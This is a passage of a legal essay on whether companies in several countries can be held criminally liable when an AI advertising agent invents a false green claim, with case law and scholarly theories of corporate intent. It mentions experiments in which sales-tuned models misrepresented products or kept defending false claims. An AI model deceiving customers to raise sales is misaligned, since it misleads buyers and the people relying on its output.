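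Bär & Karrer expected the PostFinance ruling, which protected the company, to make prosecutors investigate individual employees more thoroughly. It also expected prosecutors to be more cautious about dropping those cases, since doing so could amount to admitting that nobody had committed the offence. In a case about AI, prosecutors would probably investigate the people who chose, tuned and monitored the system.

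### The Netherlands: intent without an intending employee?

Dutch law is less tied to an individual's guilt. Article 51 of the Dutch Penal Code states that companies can commit offences but leaves the courts to work out how. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands set out its approach in the *Drijfmest* ("slurry") ruling of 21 October 2003, a case about spreading slurry on farmland.

A company commits the act if a court can reasonably attribute the conduct to it. An important guide is whether the conduct took place within the company's sphere, which may be so if one or more of these circumstances apply:

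- somebody who works for the company, as an employee or otherwise, acted or failed to act
- the conduct was part of the company's normal business
- the conduct was useful to the company in its business
- the company could decide whether the conduct took place, and in practice it accepted this or similar conduct, which includes failing to take reasonable care to prevent it.

The detergent advert fits this test well. Advertising is part of the company's normal business, the false claim sold more detergent, and the company could have stopped it at any time. Its failure to review the adverts could count as acceptance. The software agent is not a "somebody", but a court does not need all four circumstances. The employees who left the agent unchecked are also people who failed to act.

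The *Drijfmest* circumstances deal with conduct, so a prosecutor must prove intent separately. The Supreme Court returned to this in April 2016. A court can sometimes attribute an employee's intent to the company, and the employee does not have to be a director. More unusually, the court held that the people who acted for the company do not always need to have had the intent themselves. In some circumstances a judge can infer the company's intent from its policy or from how it operates in practice. (Australian federal law uses a company's culture in a comparable way.)

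Among the six countries' laws, this offers the most promising route to convicting a company of an offence of intent when no employee is guilty of it. A court could consider that the detergent company, as an organisation, set sales as the only target for tuning, kept the plant's figures out of the system and arranged for nobody to read the results. It could do so even if no one person designed the whole arrangement.

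It is difficult to infer intent from such an arrangement. The lowest form of intent in Dutch law, conditional intent, means knowingly accepting a considerable chance that something will happen. In the known-risk version, the company kept publishing after its staff had seen the agent invent an award, and a judge could plausibly infer acceptance from that. In the no-warning version, the company had tested the agent and found no invented claims. It was careless about accuracy, but it is hard to see how it *knowingly* accepted a risk that nobody in the company had thought of.

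Under the fourth *Drijfmest* circumstance, failing to take reasonable care counts as acceptance. Acceptance in this sense helps to decide whether the conduct belongs to the company, and it would be a mistake for a prosecutor to use it to prove intent as well. Every careless company would then become an intentional offender, and the distinction between the conduct and intent parts of the offence would disappear.

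According to Ververken's *De beoordeling van het moreel element van misdrijven bij rechtspersonen*, when Belgium introduced corporate criminal liability in 1999, lawyers there feared that courts would take a similar shortcut and derive a company's mental state automatically from the intent or carelessness of its staff. This would amount to liability without fault, which Dutch and Belgian law both reject.

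The split-knowledge version is a more open question in the Netherlands than in Switzerland. If the company had deliberately set up its departments so that energy figures never reached marketing, a judge might infer from that policy an intention to mislead that neither employee had. If nobody had thought to have the two departments talk to each other, the judge would have much less evidence of intent.

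A Dutch authority may not need to prove intent, because regulators can deal with misleading consumer advertising through administrative fines. *De functioneel dader als overtreder in het bestuursrecht* reports that the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, adopted the criminal courts' *Drijfmest* criteria in two rulings of 31 May 2023, after another administrative court had already done so. A regulator could therefore rely on the four *Drijfmest* circumstances to treat the advert as the company's own.

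### Germany: fines for poor supervision

German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, but the authorities can fine it under sections 30 and 130 of the Administrative Offences Act. Section 30 allows a fine if somebody in a leading position, such as a director or a senior manager with supervisory duties, commits a crime or an administrative offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. The authorities do not always have to bring a case against that person, or even establish which of several leaders was responsible.

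The leader's breach is often the administrative offence in section 130. The owner of a business, or the directors if a company owns it, must take the supervisory measures needed to prevent breaches of the business's legal duties. They commit the offence if they intentionally or carelessly fail to do so and someone then commits a breach that is punishable by a penalty or a fine and that proper supervision would have prevented or made much more difficult.

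Together, these sections allow a company to be fined when a junior employee lies deliberately and a director is careless, even if the director does not know about the lie. If the junior copywriter at the detergent company knowingly published the 100% figure and the directors had never arranged for anyone to check the adverts, the prosecutor could base the fine on the directors' poor supervision.

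### The DWS fine

Under the German system, DWS, the fund management business of Deutsche Bank, received one of Europe's largest greenwashing penalties in April 2025. The case began when Desiree Fixler, a former chief sustainability officer at DWS, said publicly in 2021 that it had exaggerated its record on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. DWS had described hundreds of billions of its assets as "ESG integrated". According to Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27 Million in German Greenwashing Case* (2025), Fixler said the label did not lead the fund managers concerned to take any meaningful action.

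Frankfurt prosecutors opened an investigation in early 2022 and raided the company that year and again in 2024. dpa-AFX's *Deutsche Bank Tochter zahlt Millionen wegen Greenwashing* (2025) reports that they suspected investment fraud. After the first raid, they said there was evidence that ESG factors were considered in only a minority of investments, contrary to the funds' sales prospectuses. The chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, resigned, and prosecutors began a formal investigation of him in July 2023, according to IPE, a magazine for institutional investors.

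On 2 April 2025 the prosecutors announced a €25 million fine against two companies, DWS Group and DWS Investment. They found that between mid-2020 and the end of January 2023 the companies had advertised ESG products intensively and given the impression that DWS was a market leader in sustainable finance. According to the prosecutors, the business was still changing how it worked and wholly or partly failed to live up to this impression. They found that statements such as those calling DWS a "leader" in ESG, or ESG "an integral part of our DNA", did not match reality. They also said a company's public statements "must not go beyond what can actually be implemented", as Simmons & Simmons' *Historically high ESG-fine in Germany for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reports.

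DWS (2025) described the finding as a "negligent infringement" involving past shortcomings in its documents, controls and marketing statements about ESG. The company accepted the fine, admitted that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant" and said it had improved its controls. A Greenpeace finance expert welcomed the fine and said deceiving consumers was fraud, but the prosecutors had not found fraud. They also could not confirm their suspicions of investment fraud or misleading marketing against Wöhrmann, according to IPE's *DWS greenwashing probe examined €20bn fund as ex-CEO Wöhrmann cleared*.

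DWS did not name the provision behind the fine in its statement. Insurance Journal reports that prosecutors thought DWS had not monitored the situation carefully enough, which sounds like a failure of supervision under section 130. Section 30 normally limits the punishment for a negligent crime to €5 million, but German authorities can exceed the normal limits to take away the profit from an offence, and some financial laws set higher limits. Either exception may explain the size of the fine.

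The US Securities and Exchange Commission had already dealt with the same behaviour. In September 2023 DWS agreed to pay it $19 million over misleading statements about how it used ESG factors, without admitting or denying the findings. The authorities in both countries did not have to prove that anyone at DWS had meant to deceive investors.

The DWS case differs from the detergent company's, although both involve green claims that went beyond the facts and a business that failed to check them. People at DWS wrote and approved the slogans, and Fixler had publicly challenged the company's record more than a year before the period in question ended. For at least part of that time, DWS looked more like the known-risk version of the detergent case than the no-warning one. The DWS case also shows that a prosecutor does not need an exact false figure, although "100% renewable energy" would be much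 easier to disprove than a claim about a company's DNA.

### Supervising software under section 130

In the no-warning version, a German prosecutor could probably show that the directors had supervised the AI agent badly, because they let it advertise for weeks without anyone comparing its claims with the plant's figures. Carelessness is enough for that part of section 130, so the prosecutor would only need to prove that a careful director would have arranged some checks, not that any director foresaw an invented claim.

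The prosecutor must also point to the breach that better supervision would have prevented. If that breach is deliberately misleading advertising under section 16 of the Unfair Competition Act, someone must have intended it. The prosecutor need not identify that person, but an AI agent cannot commit the offence in an employee's place. German lawyers disagree about how much of the mental element the underlying breach needs. A court might interpret this requirement in the prosecutor's favour, but it would have to read it very loosely to find deliberately misleading advertising where no human intended to mislead.

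The prosecutor would do better with a duty that people can breach through carelessness. Since 2022 German law has allowed fines for careless as well as deliberate misleading practices that harm consumers across several EU countries. The authorities can impose them only as part of coordinated European enforcement, and for a large company the maximum is 4% of its turnover in the countries affected. If the detergent was sold across Europe, the directors' failure to check the adverts could be enough for a fine, even though nobody at the company had lied.

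## Can a company's systems, or the AI itself, count as its mind?

German authorities might fine the detergent company because its directors were careless, but fraud requires knowledge, intent or dishonesty. Several legal scholars think that even if nobody at the company had that state of mind, a court could find it in the way the company works, including its procedures and software. Australia has had a law along these lines for decades, though prosecutors have hardly used it.

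### Corporate culture in Australian law

Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code deals separately with a company's acts and its state of mind. Under section 12.2, a company answers for what its agents do within their actual or apparent authority, as The Legal 500's *Australia White Collar* (2025) explains. Section 12.3 covers offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. It attributes that state of mind to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". A prosecutor can prove this by showing that:

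- the board carried out the conduct with the necessary state of mind, or authorised or permitted the offence
- a "high managerial agent", whose conduct can fairly represent the company's policy, did the same
- a corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaches of the law in question
- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance with that law.

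The rules about boards and high managerial agents resemble the English ones, except that an Australian company has a defence if it took proper care to stop a high managerial agent. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, a guide for lawyers who use the Code, the culture rules allow a court to attribute any agent's fault to the company, however minor the agent's role.

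Under the Australian rules, "corporate culture" means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the company or in the part of it where the activity took place. A marketing department can therefore have its own culture. A court can also consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a high managerial agent to allow it. St Regis's written environmental policy helped it in the English Court of Appeal, but under the Australian rules a prosecutor could have countered the policy with evidence that staff expected managers to overlook false records.

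Lawyers disagree about whether these rules still require a guilty human. The words "commission of the offence" suggest that somebody must have committed one, and the Attorney-General's Department thinks the better view is that an agent of the company must have acted with intention, knowledge or recklessness. But the legal scholar Eric Colvin thinks a company's culture can supply the fault even if no individual was at fault.

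The Department tests Colvin's reading on a construction company that neglects safety, where a crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter by negligence, but on Colvin's reading its slack safety culture might also prove an intention to kill, which would remove the distinction between murder and manslaughter. Similarly, if a slack attitude to checking adverts were enough to prove intent to deceive, careless advertisers would be guilty of fraud.

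The wording is open enough that the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended clarifying it in 2020. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, explain that the change would make clear that a prosecutor need not prove an individual committed the complete offence. On the current wording, the Department's reading seems safer, and a prosecution in the no-warning version of the detergent example would fail under that reading.

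The culture rules would be more useful in the known-risk version. If the manager was reckless in letting the AI agent carry on, and her department routinely published whatever the agent wrote, a prosecutor could attribute her recklessness to the company even if she was quite junior. That would help only if recklessness is enough for the offence. The Department infers that the culture rules cannot turn an employee's recklessness into corporate intention.

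For the split-knowledge version, the Code has a separate rule on negligence. According to Allens' *What kind of individual wrongdoing could cause a corporation to be held* (2022), a court can combine the conduct of any number of employees to decide whether a company was negligent. Evidence of negligence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who need it. This rule fits the case of the engineer and her marketing colleague well, but it does not help a prosecutor who has to prove knowledge or dishonesty.

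No court had decided a case on the culture provisions when Bant and Faugno wrote. One prosecution, *R v Potter* (2015), went to trial, but the judge dismissed it before it reached the jury, partly because section 12.3 does not mention dishonesty. The Department thinks the section covers dishonesty anyway, because the Code defines it for fraud as knowing that conduct is dishonest by ordinary standards, which is a form of knowledge. Many federal statutes also exclude the rules. In 2015 Greg Medcraft, who chaired the Australian financial regulator, told senators that the rules covered only limited parts of company law and did not extend to financial services (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, *Answers to Questions on Notice*). The lack of convictions therefore shows that the rules have been hard to use, but not how a court would apply them to software.

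### Reading intent from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has developed a theory called systems intentionality. In it, she tries to connect how a company works to the specific states of mind that offences require, a connection the culture rules leave vague.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, argues that a company's systems, policies and practices both reveal its state of mind and put it into effect. She reasons that a company has no brain or memory, so it can pursue a purpose only through some system, such as a board meeting, a standard procedure, a staff habit or a piece of software. On this view, a court would look at how the system works in practice and interpret it objectively, much as it interprets a document. What any individual employee was thinking may not matter.

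She illustrates this with a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe evidently means to bake, and to bake a cake. It makes no difference if a food processor beats the eggs, or if a helper folds in the flour while hoping the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes and never changes the method, an observer may reasonably conclude that the cook wants pancakes.

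The theory separates general intention from specific intention. A company has a general intention to engage in the conduct its system produces, because a system exists to coordinate conduct. Whether it also has a specific intention to bring about a particular result depends on the system's features. The company also knows the main features the system needs to work. If it says the conduct was a mistake, it has to produce evidence of one.

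The detergent company's general intention is easy to find. It set up a system to write and publish persuasive adverts without review, and the system did so. But fraud also requires dishonesty and an intention to gain by a false representation, and the prosecutor would have to infer these much more specific elements from the system.

Bant and Faugno suggest two ways to find intent in a company's system. A court can treat a result as intended if the system could produce effectively nothing else. The case for intent is also stronger if the company sets up the system to run for a long time and it cannot operate without repeated acts that are bound to cause significant harm. The lack of any checks can then count as part of the design.

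The detergent company does not fit the first description. In El and Zou's experiment, even the Llama model trained on sales misrepresented the product in fewer than 4% of its pitches, so such a system can produce many honest adverts. Truthful adverts also sell detergent, so a sales target is not an intent to deceive. The second description is more plausible for a company that publishes thousands of adverts, because a few are almost bound to be false. But an occasional exaggeration about detergent may not count as significant harm.

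A supporter of the theory could reply that the company chose more than a target, since it rewarded the agent for sales but not for accuracy. Bant regards default settings and omitted steps as especially good evidence of what a company wants. The reply is stronger if the company considered an accuracy check and rejected it. If nobody thought of one, its absence looks much more like an oversight.

How the false claim arose could also matter. A single hallucination resembles Bant's example of a genuine systems error, a food processor that breaks down halfway through a recipe. But if "100% renewable energy" spread through the adverts because it sold well, the tuning did what the company had set it up to do. The longer the company left that process running, the harder it would be to call the result an accident. The company could still answer that it had intended to favour wording that sold and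 had never discovered that the wording was false.

### What the company knew, and when a system becomes an act

The Law Commission doubted whether systems intentionality could establish the specific knowledge that most offences require. In its example, the head of customer relations knows that a debtor is about to default, and the finance director knows that the company cannot survive without the payment. The chair, who knows neither fact, announces that the company is a going concern.

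Bant and Faugno would combine what employees know only if their jobs form connected parts of one system, which is probably not true of the people in this example. The result might change if the company's accounts team had received notice of the default, because public statements about its finances depend on the accounts. If the company had arranged for bad news to stay in the accounts department, Bant and Faugno would say that the company itself had made the statement recklessly or with wilful blindness.

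The same question would decide the split-knowledge version. If the plant normally checked energy claims, the engineer's knowledge was part of the system for making them, and a decision to launch the AI agent without that check would be strong evidence against the company. If the plant and the marketing department had never dealt with each other, Bant's theory would not combine what their employees knew. Dutch courts, which can infer intent from a company's policy, might make a similar distinction.

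Horder has a more basic objection to fault based on systems or culture. A fraud is an act committed at a particular time, and a procedure is a continuing state of affairs, so the procedure may explain why somebody committed the fraud but cannot itself be the fraud.

This is a good argument against convicting a company merely for having a bad culture. It is less effective against Bant's theory, under which a court can treat publishing the advert as the act and use the system only to establish the state of mind behind it. People's knowledge and intentions are also continuing states, and courts routinely connect them with particular acts.

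Horder also raises the concern that it might be unfair to call a whole company a fraudster if the bad practice was confined to one part of it and standards were otherwise high. Bant would examine the system that produced the conduct, so good practice elsewhere might not clear the company. Horder would rather treat evidence of good systems as a defence, as the UK's failure-to-prevent offences do.

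### The Captain Cook College case

Some judges of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, supported Bant's theory in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. The college could claim a student's fee from the government once the student had stayed enrolled until a certain date.

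The college knew that recruiters might sign up people who were unsuitable for a course or did not realise they had enrolled. It removed its safeguards against this, including a follow-up call to new students. The consumer regulator brought a civil case for unconscionable conduct, which roughly means business behaviour so far below accepted standards that it offends conscience. The High Court dismissed appeals by the college and Mr Wills, its acting chief executive for part of the period.

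Justice Gordon adopted Bant's approach and wrote that "a corporate system can be understood as a manifestation of corporate intentionality", in a passage quoted by the law firm Macpherson Kelley. Justice Edelman separately reached a similar position, which he called "systems liability". Cheong writes in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning, but Bant calls it only arguable that they endorsed it. How much they agreed with matters because seven judges heard the case.

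Gordon and Edelman may also differ on when a system belongs to the company. Edelman referred to a system built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company", while Gordon accepted that one can develop from everyday practice. Bant prefers Gordon's approach, because otherwise directors could disown a longstanding practice by saying they had never noticed it. The AI agent would probably count as part of the detergent company's system on either test if senior managers had approved its use. It would be less clear if marketing staff had started using the agent without asking anybody.

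The case makes it easier to argue that a company can act intentionally without a guilty individual. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, a University of Melbourne commentary in Pursuit, predicts that the ruling will cover wrongdoing through AI. *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (Bant, 2024), a message to other lawyers, suggests that the court's reasoning arguably applies across civil and criminal law, but the High Court was not deciding a criminal case. The Law Society Journal describes the systems route as one for "an appropriate case", which leaves later courts to decide which cases are appropriate.

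The legal test for unconscionable conduct was also easier to meet than the test for fraud. According to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, if a company set up a system that created a foreseeable risk, and that risk materialised, it is irrelevant whether the company intended it to. In a fraud case, however, the prosecutor must prove an intention to gain by a false statement.

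The facts were also worse for the college, which knew about the danger and removed the protection against it. The closest equivalent would be a detergent company that had employees review every advert, saw them catch an invented award and then abolished the review to save time. In the no-warning version, nobody knew of a danger and there was no safeguard to remove.

### Extending the company's mind to its software

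Diamantis, who criticised the American rule of employer liability for failing to cover algorithms, has proposed a different solution based on the philosophy of mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the brain. In their best-known example, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. They argued that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because he always carries the notebook, can easily consult it and trusts its contents.

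Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies this idea to companies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* reports his view that the law must sometimes treat a company as knowing what its servers hold and intending what its automated systems decide. The basic condition is that the algorithm does a job an employee would otherwise do. Diamantis says in a summary for the Oxford Law Blogs that the company should then have the same mental states as one whose employees behaved the same way.

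These two ways of putting the idea could lead to different results for the detergent advert. The company's records showed 40%, so if a company knows what is on its servers, this one knew the truth in all three versions. It also "intended" what the AI agent decided to publish. A court could combine that knowledge and intent and conclude that the company had lied.

Comparing the agent with an employee is better for the company. A copywriter who used a stock phrase about renewable energy without ever seeing the plant's figures would be careless or perhaps reckless, but not a fraudster. If she had the correct figure open on her screen and repeatedly wrote "100%", a jury would probably conclude that she was lying. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on what information the AI agent could use. Having the correct figure stored somewhere would not be enough, just as Otto would not know an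 address from a notebook that he had locked in a cupboard and forgotten.

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposed treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The detergent company meets both conditions, because it tuned the AI agent, could switch it off and profited from its adverts. If an outside marketing agency ran the agent, the two companies might argue over which of them employed it.

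Calling the AI agent an employee would deal with one of the obstacles to using *respondeat superior*, but it would not show that the agent knew anything or meant to deceive anyone. A prosecutor would still need something like the theory in *The Extended Corporate Mind* to supply the state of mind.

### Is it only a pattern?

A sceptic might say that these theories rely on redefining intent. The AI agent wrote "100% renewable energy" because similar phrases were common in its training data and its adverts that used them sold well. Saying that the agent or the company "intended" the falsehood may just be a convenient way to describe that pattern.

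Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that the law uses intent to decide who should bear blame or risk, and has never used it simply to describe what goes on in someone's head. Courts infer intent from behaviour, impute one person's intent to another and sometimes rely on a fiction. On this view, a court that attributes intent to a company because of how its software behaves is doing something familiar.

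The reply is only partly convincing for a serious crime. A jury does infer a human defendant's intent from her behaviour, but she may not have had that intent. The detergent manager can deny that she was dishonest, and the jury may believe her. If a company's pattern of behaviour *is* its intent, the company can't make a similar denial once the pattern is proved.

Testing how the system behaves in other circumstances would give the company evidence it could contest. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far an AI system functions like an intentional actor. For example, an investigator could give the detergent agent the 40% figure and see whether it corrected the advert or kept the claim and found new ways to defend it. The customer-service experiment tested eighteen models in a similar way, and its results varied widely, so a test like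 this can distinguish between systems.

Persistent deception in such a test would be good evidence about the software. To use it against the company, the prosecutor would also need a rule that attributes the software's functional intent to the company. No English or American court has adopted such a rule for fraud.

### Measuring what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to put a number on corporate knowledge. The idea is that a company knows a fact if it can find the fact quickly and reliably. Perrier calls any method of finding and checking a fact a pipeline, and gives each one a score between 0 and 1:

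score = speed × reliability

Speed is 1 ÷ (1 + T ÷ R), where T is the average time the method takes and R is a reference time that suits the context. Reliability is the chance that the system retrieves the information, writes an answer and checks it without error. If errors in the three steps are independent, reliability is the product of the three success rates. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. If that score reaches a threshold set for the legal context, the company counts as knowing the fact.

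Suppose the detergent company has an AI search tool that can find the plant's 40% figure in 2 seconds, and the reference time is 10 seconds. The tool's speed score is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 ÷ 10), or about 0.83. If retrieval succeeds 95% of the time, the written answer is accurate 98% of the time and the check works 97% of the time, its reliability score is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.75. This is above the 0.7 threshold used in Perrier's simulation, so the company would count as knowing the figure.

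Now suppose the company has no search tool, and someone in marketing has to phone the engineer, who always gives the right answer after ten minutes. With the same reference time, the score falls to about 0.02, and the company counts as not knowing how its factory gets its energy. If the reference time is an hour, the score is about 0.86, and the company counts as knowing. A court would have to choose the reference time and the threshold without guidance from the formula.

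Perrier's simulation has the same difficulty. It compares two imaginary companies searching 62 documents. In one task, both found the right material without error. The company with modern AI search took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83, while the company with an old keyword search took 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63. Only the faster company passed the threshold, although it is hard to see why a delay of less than four seconds should affect guilt.

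Under this measure, a company has actual knowledge of a fact only if it ran a reliable search. A company that could easily have found the fact but did not look has only constructive knowledge, meaning it ought to have known. Perrier reserves wilful blindness for a company that deliberately avoids an easy and reliable check. He reserves recklessness for one that relies on a method despite evidence that it is unreliable, or uses a high-stakes system without any testing.

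In the no-warning version, nobody searched for the energy figure before the advert appeared, so under Perrier's formula the company would have at most constructive knowledge, which is not enough for the Fraud Act. The result could be different if the AI agent had retrieved the 40% figure through a reliable search and then published the 100% figure anyway. But the formula measures only knowledge, so the prosecutor would still have to prove dishonesty and intent in some other way.

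### Tracing the AI's behaviour back to people

Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", which uses the AI's behaviour as evidence about the humans behind it. They would treat how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it makes predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. They would then graph how developers, companies, users and AI systems influenced one another, and use the graph to divide responsibility among the people and companies.

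For the detergent advert, the graph would link the false sentence to the sales-only tuning, the missing accuracy check and the people who decided on them. That could be very useful in the known-risk version, where several managers might each say that someone else was in charge of the agent. But Mukherjee and Chang present their method as a way to find human fault, and do not want to give AI systems legal personality. In the no-warning version, even an accurate graph would lead only to people who were careless at most.

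### Making the AI a legal person

A more drastic option is to let courts convict the AI agent itself. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List tentatively argues that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents, as companies do. The law already gives companies, which are not human, their own rights and duties, and it could in principle do the same for software.

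The Law Commission discussed legal personality for AI systems in its 2025 paper but did not recommend it. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission thought it unclear whether any current system was advanced enough. It thought legal personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from some of the risk, and give the systems themselves a reason to avoid liability. But developers might use an AI system to avoid claims they ought to face. The system would also need money or other assets to be worth suing, and the law would need some way to punish it for a crime.

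Parliament would have to decide which AI systems count as persons and which are only tools, and whether each AI person must have a human or corporate owner. A prosecutor would then have to prove that a particular AI person had committed fraud. The present test for dishonesty starts with what the defendant actually knew or believed, so the court would face the same argument about patterns and intent.

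Convicting the AI agent would establish only the agent's guilt, because the company would be a separate defendant. The English senior manager rule would not make the company guilty of the agent's offence, because the agent would still not be an "individual". Under the identification doctrine, a prosecutor could revive the argument that the agent was the board's delegate, but would have to persuade a court to extend a rule that judges have built around living people.

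Giving the AI agent legal personality might make the company liable for failing to prevent the fraud. Section 199 of the 2023 Act might apply if the agent could be a "person" who provided services for the company and could commit fraud intending to benefit it. That offence does not require the company to have a guilty mind, so a conviction would not show that it had one.

Making the software a legal person might even help the company defend itself against the strict liability offences in the 2024 consumer Act. The company cannot currently blame its software as "another person". It could try to if the software became one, but it would still have to prove its own diligence. A parent company is not guilty of fraud just because its subsidiary is, and the detergent company could make the same argument about its AI agent.

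## Should a company be convicted when nobody in it was at fault?

Diamantis and Bant look for a guilty mind in a company's software or working practices because they think a company should sometimes answer for a deception that none of its employees intended. Even if a court could find a guilty mind there, it would need a good reason to do so. The Law Commission points out that not every harm leads to civil liability and that only certain conduct is criminal. If nobody is liable for what an AI system did, the Commission would ask whether that is unsatisfactory, given what civil and criminal liability are for.

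The answer depends partly on what "fault" means. Nobody in the no-warning version of the detergent example was dishonest, but somebody may well have been careless, because the company published for weeks without comparing its adverts with its own records. A company that made every reasonable check and still published a false claim would be innocent in a much stronger sense. Convicting the careless company of carelessness is easier to justify than convicting either company of fraud.

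### The case for a conviction

Suppose two detergent companies use the same AI agent to write their adverts. The first pays three people to check the adverts, and the second has nobody check them. Sooner or later, one of the checkers will see a claim she knows is false, and she may let it through to meet a sales target. The first company could then be guilty of fraud. The second has nobody who could make that choice, so under the fraud laws alone, it has reduced its legal risk by not checking. If the law rewards companies for knowing less about their own adverts, more of them will avoid checking.

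The detergent company also profited from the false claim, probably at the expense of competitors who described their products accurately. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that if nobody answers for a crime committed by an AI agent, the result is unjust to the victim and there is no deterrent.

Finally, the company can best prevent the claim. It can look up how much renewable energy its plant uses, while a shopper has no practical way to check. The Law Commission gives a similar reason for the rules on defective products, which partly aim to put responsibility on the businesses best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. Those rules provide compensation, but the same reasoning could support a criminal offence if companies would otherwise ignore the risk.

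### The case against

People take a fraud conviction to mean that somebody was dishonest. Banks, customers and public bodies may refuse to deal with the company because they think it cannot be trusted. In the no-warning version, the conviction would itself be misleading, which would make it an odd punishment for a misleading statement. It would also be harder to tell careless companies from dishonest ones if both had the same conviction on their records.

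Punishment is also hard to justify when the defendant could not reasonably have acted differently. If a company had already taken every sensible precaution, the only further precaution it could take after a conviction would be to stop using AI agents. Although a company cannot go to prison or feel ashamed, the law still needs to be careful about punishing it, because a fine also affects shareholders and sometimes employees, who may have had no say in how the company ran its advertising.

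The strongest argument for conviction concerns companies that choose not to check, but it depends on fraud being the only law they face. The UK's strict liability consumer offences already penalise companies that don't check. If regulators can also impose large fines without proving a guilty mind, there is less need to stretch the meaning of fraud.

### Can civil penalties do the job?

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a detergent company with a turnover of £500 million could be fined up to £50 million. The CMA would not have to prove that anybody knew the advert was false, and it could also require the company to compensate customers.

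Australia has more experience of large civil penalties for green claims. Its financial regulator, ASIC, won three cases between August 2024 and March 2025, all about investments. The law prohibited misleading the public about financial services, even unintentionally. The same breaches can be criminal offences, but ASIC chose to bring civil proceedings.

| Company | False claim | Penalty | State of mind |
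|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | Its "Sustainable Plus" pension options excluded fossil fuels, alcohol and gambling | A$11.3 million | "At least reckless, if not deliberate" |
| Vanguard | The index behind its fund screened out companies with significant business in industries such as fossil fuels | A$12.9 million | ASIC did not have to prove intent |
| Active Super | It had eliminated investments in gambling, coal mining, oil tar sands and Russia | A$10.5 million | No finding of deliberate deceit |

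The first case, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2024), resembles the known-risk version of the detergent example. In April 2021, senior managers approved an exception that let some of the company's funds hold shares in a coal producer. That month, Mercer also recorded a promotional video about its sustainable investments. It had checklists for marketing material but did not require anyone to use them. In July 2022, Mercer learned that articles criticising its fossil fuel investments were about to appear. It soon took the video off its website but left it on YouTube until September. It did not remove the last of the false statements until ASIC sued in 2023.

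ASIC did not need to prove recklessness to win, but the judge considered it when deciding whether the penalty was appropriate. Mercer and ASIC had agreed on the facts and the penalty amount, so neither side tested the evidence of recklessness at trial.

Vanguard also cooperated. According to ASIC, it admitted that its fund included securities from issuers that nobody had researched or screened. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia reduced the company's penalty for its cooperation. Ashurst's *Federal Court approves ASIC's second civil penalty of $12.9 million for greenwashing* puts the discount at 25% and reports that ASIC had originally asked for A$21.6 million.

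Active Super, a pension fund for local government workers, fought its case and lost. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v LGSS Pty Ltd (No 3)* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia judge noted that the company running the fund had never explained what had likely caused the false claims. The company accepted that it had no working system for checking its public statements, and that senior managers were responsible for this. A regulator could win a A$10.5 million penalty on that evidence, but a fraud prosecutor would have almost nothing to put to a jury.

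These cases weaken the argument for conviction, because they show that a court can take money from a company whose managers meant no harm and can also criticise it publicly. Active Super had to email its members and display a notice headed "Notification of Misconduct by Active Super" on its web pages for six months. The notice described what had gone wrong without calling it fraud, and the judge accepted that one purpose of such a notice is to punish.

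It is less clear how well the penalties deter. Mercer's penalty was about nine times its reported net profit for 2022, but it would have been a trivial cost to its American parent, which made more than US$3 billion that year. Active Super planned to pay its penalty from insurance, but the insurance money was taxable, and the members it had misled might have had to cover the tax from their retirement savings. The company's figures put their possible loss at about A$2.4 million. It asked for a penalty low enough to avoid this. The judge refused because a penalty with no noticeable effect on anyone is unlikely to deter, but he also quoted an earlier judge's question: "Who then is being deterred when only the corporation is penalised?"

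A criminal fine would have much the same problem, since it also comes out of the company's money. Detection is a problem under either system. Active Super's false claims lasted about two and a half years, and the judge said a member would have had to be "pretty diligent" to discover the truth before ASIC did.

We also cannot learn from the three cases whether the penalties changed other companies' behaviour, because all three companies made their claims before the first penalty. But by April 2023, a few months after ASIC began investigating, Active Super had trained its staff, reviewed its website and introduced monthly checks on its investments. A credible investigation may therefore be enough to make a company improve its controls.

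A substantial civil penalty seems a better response to the no-warning version than a fraud conviction. It would take away much of the benefit of not checking, without requiring a court to pretend that somebody had lied. But it would work only if the CMA found the claim and was willing to use its powers.

### Strict liability for AI greenwashing

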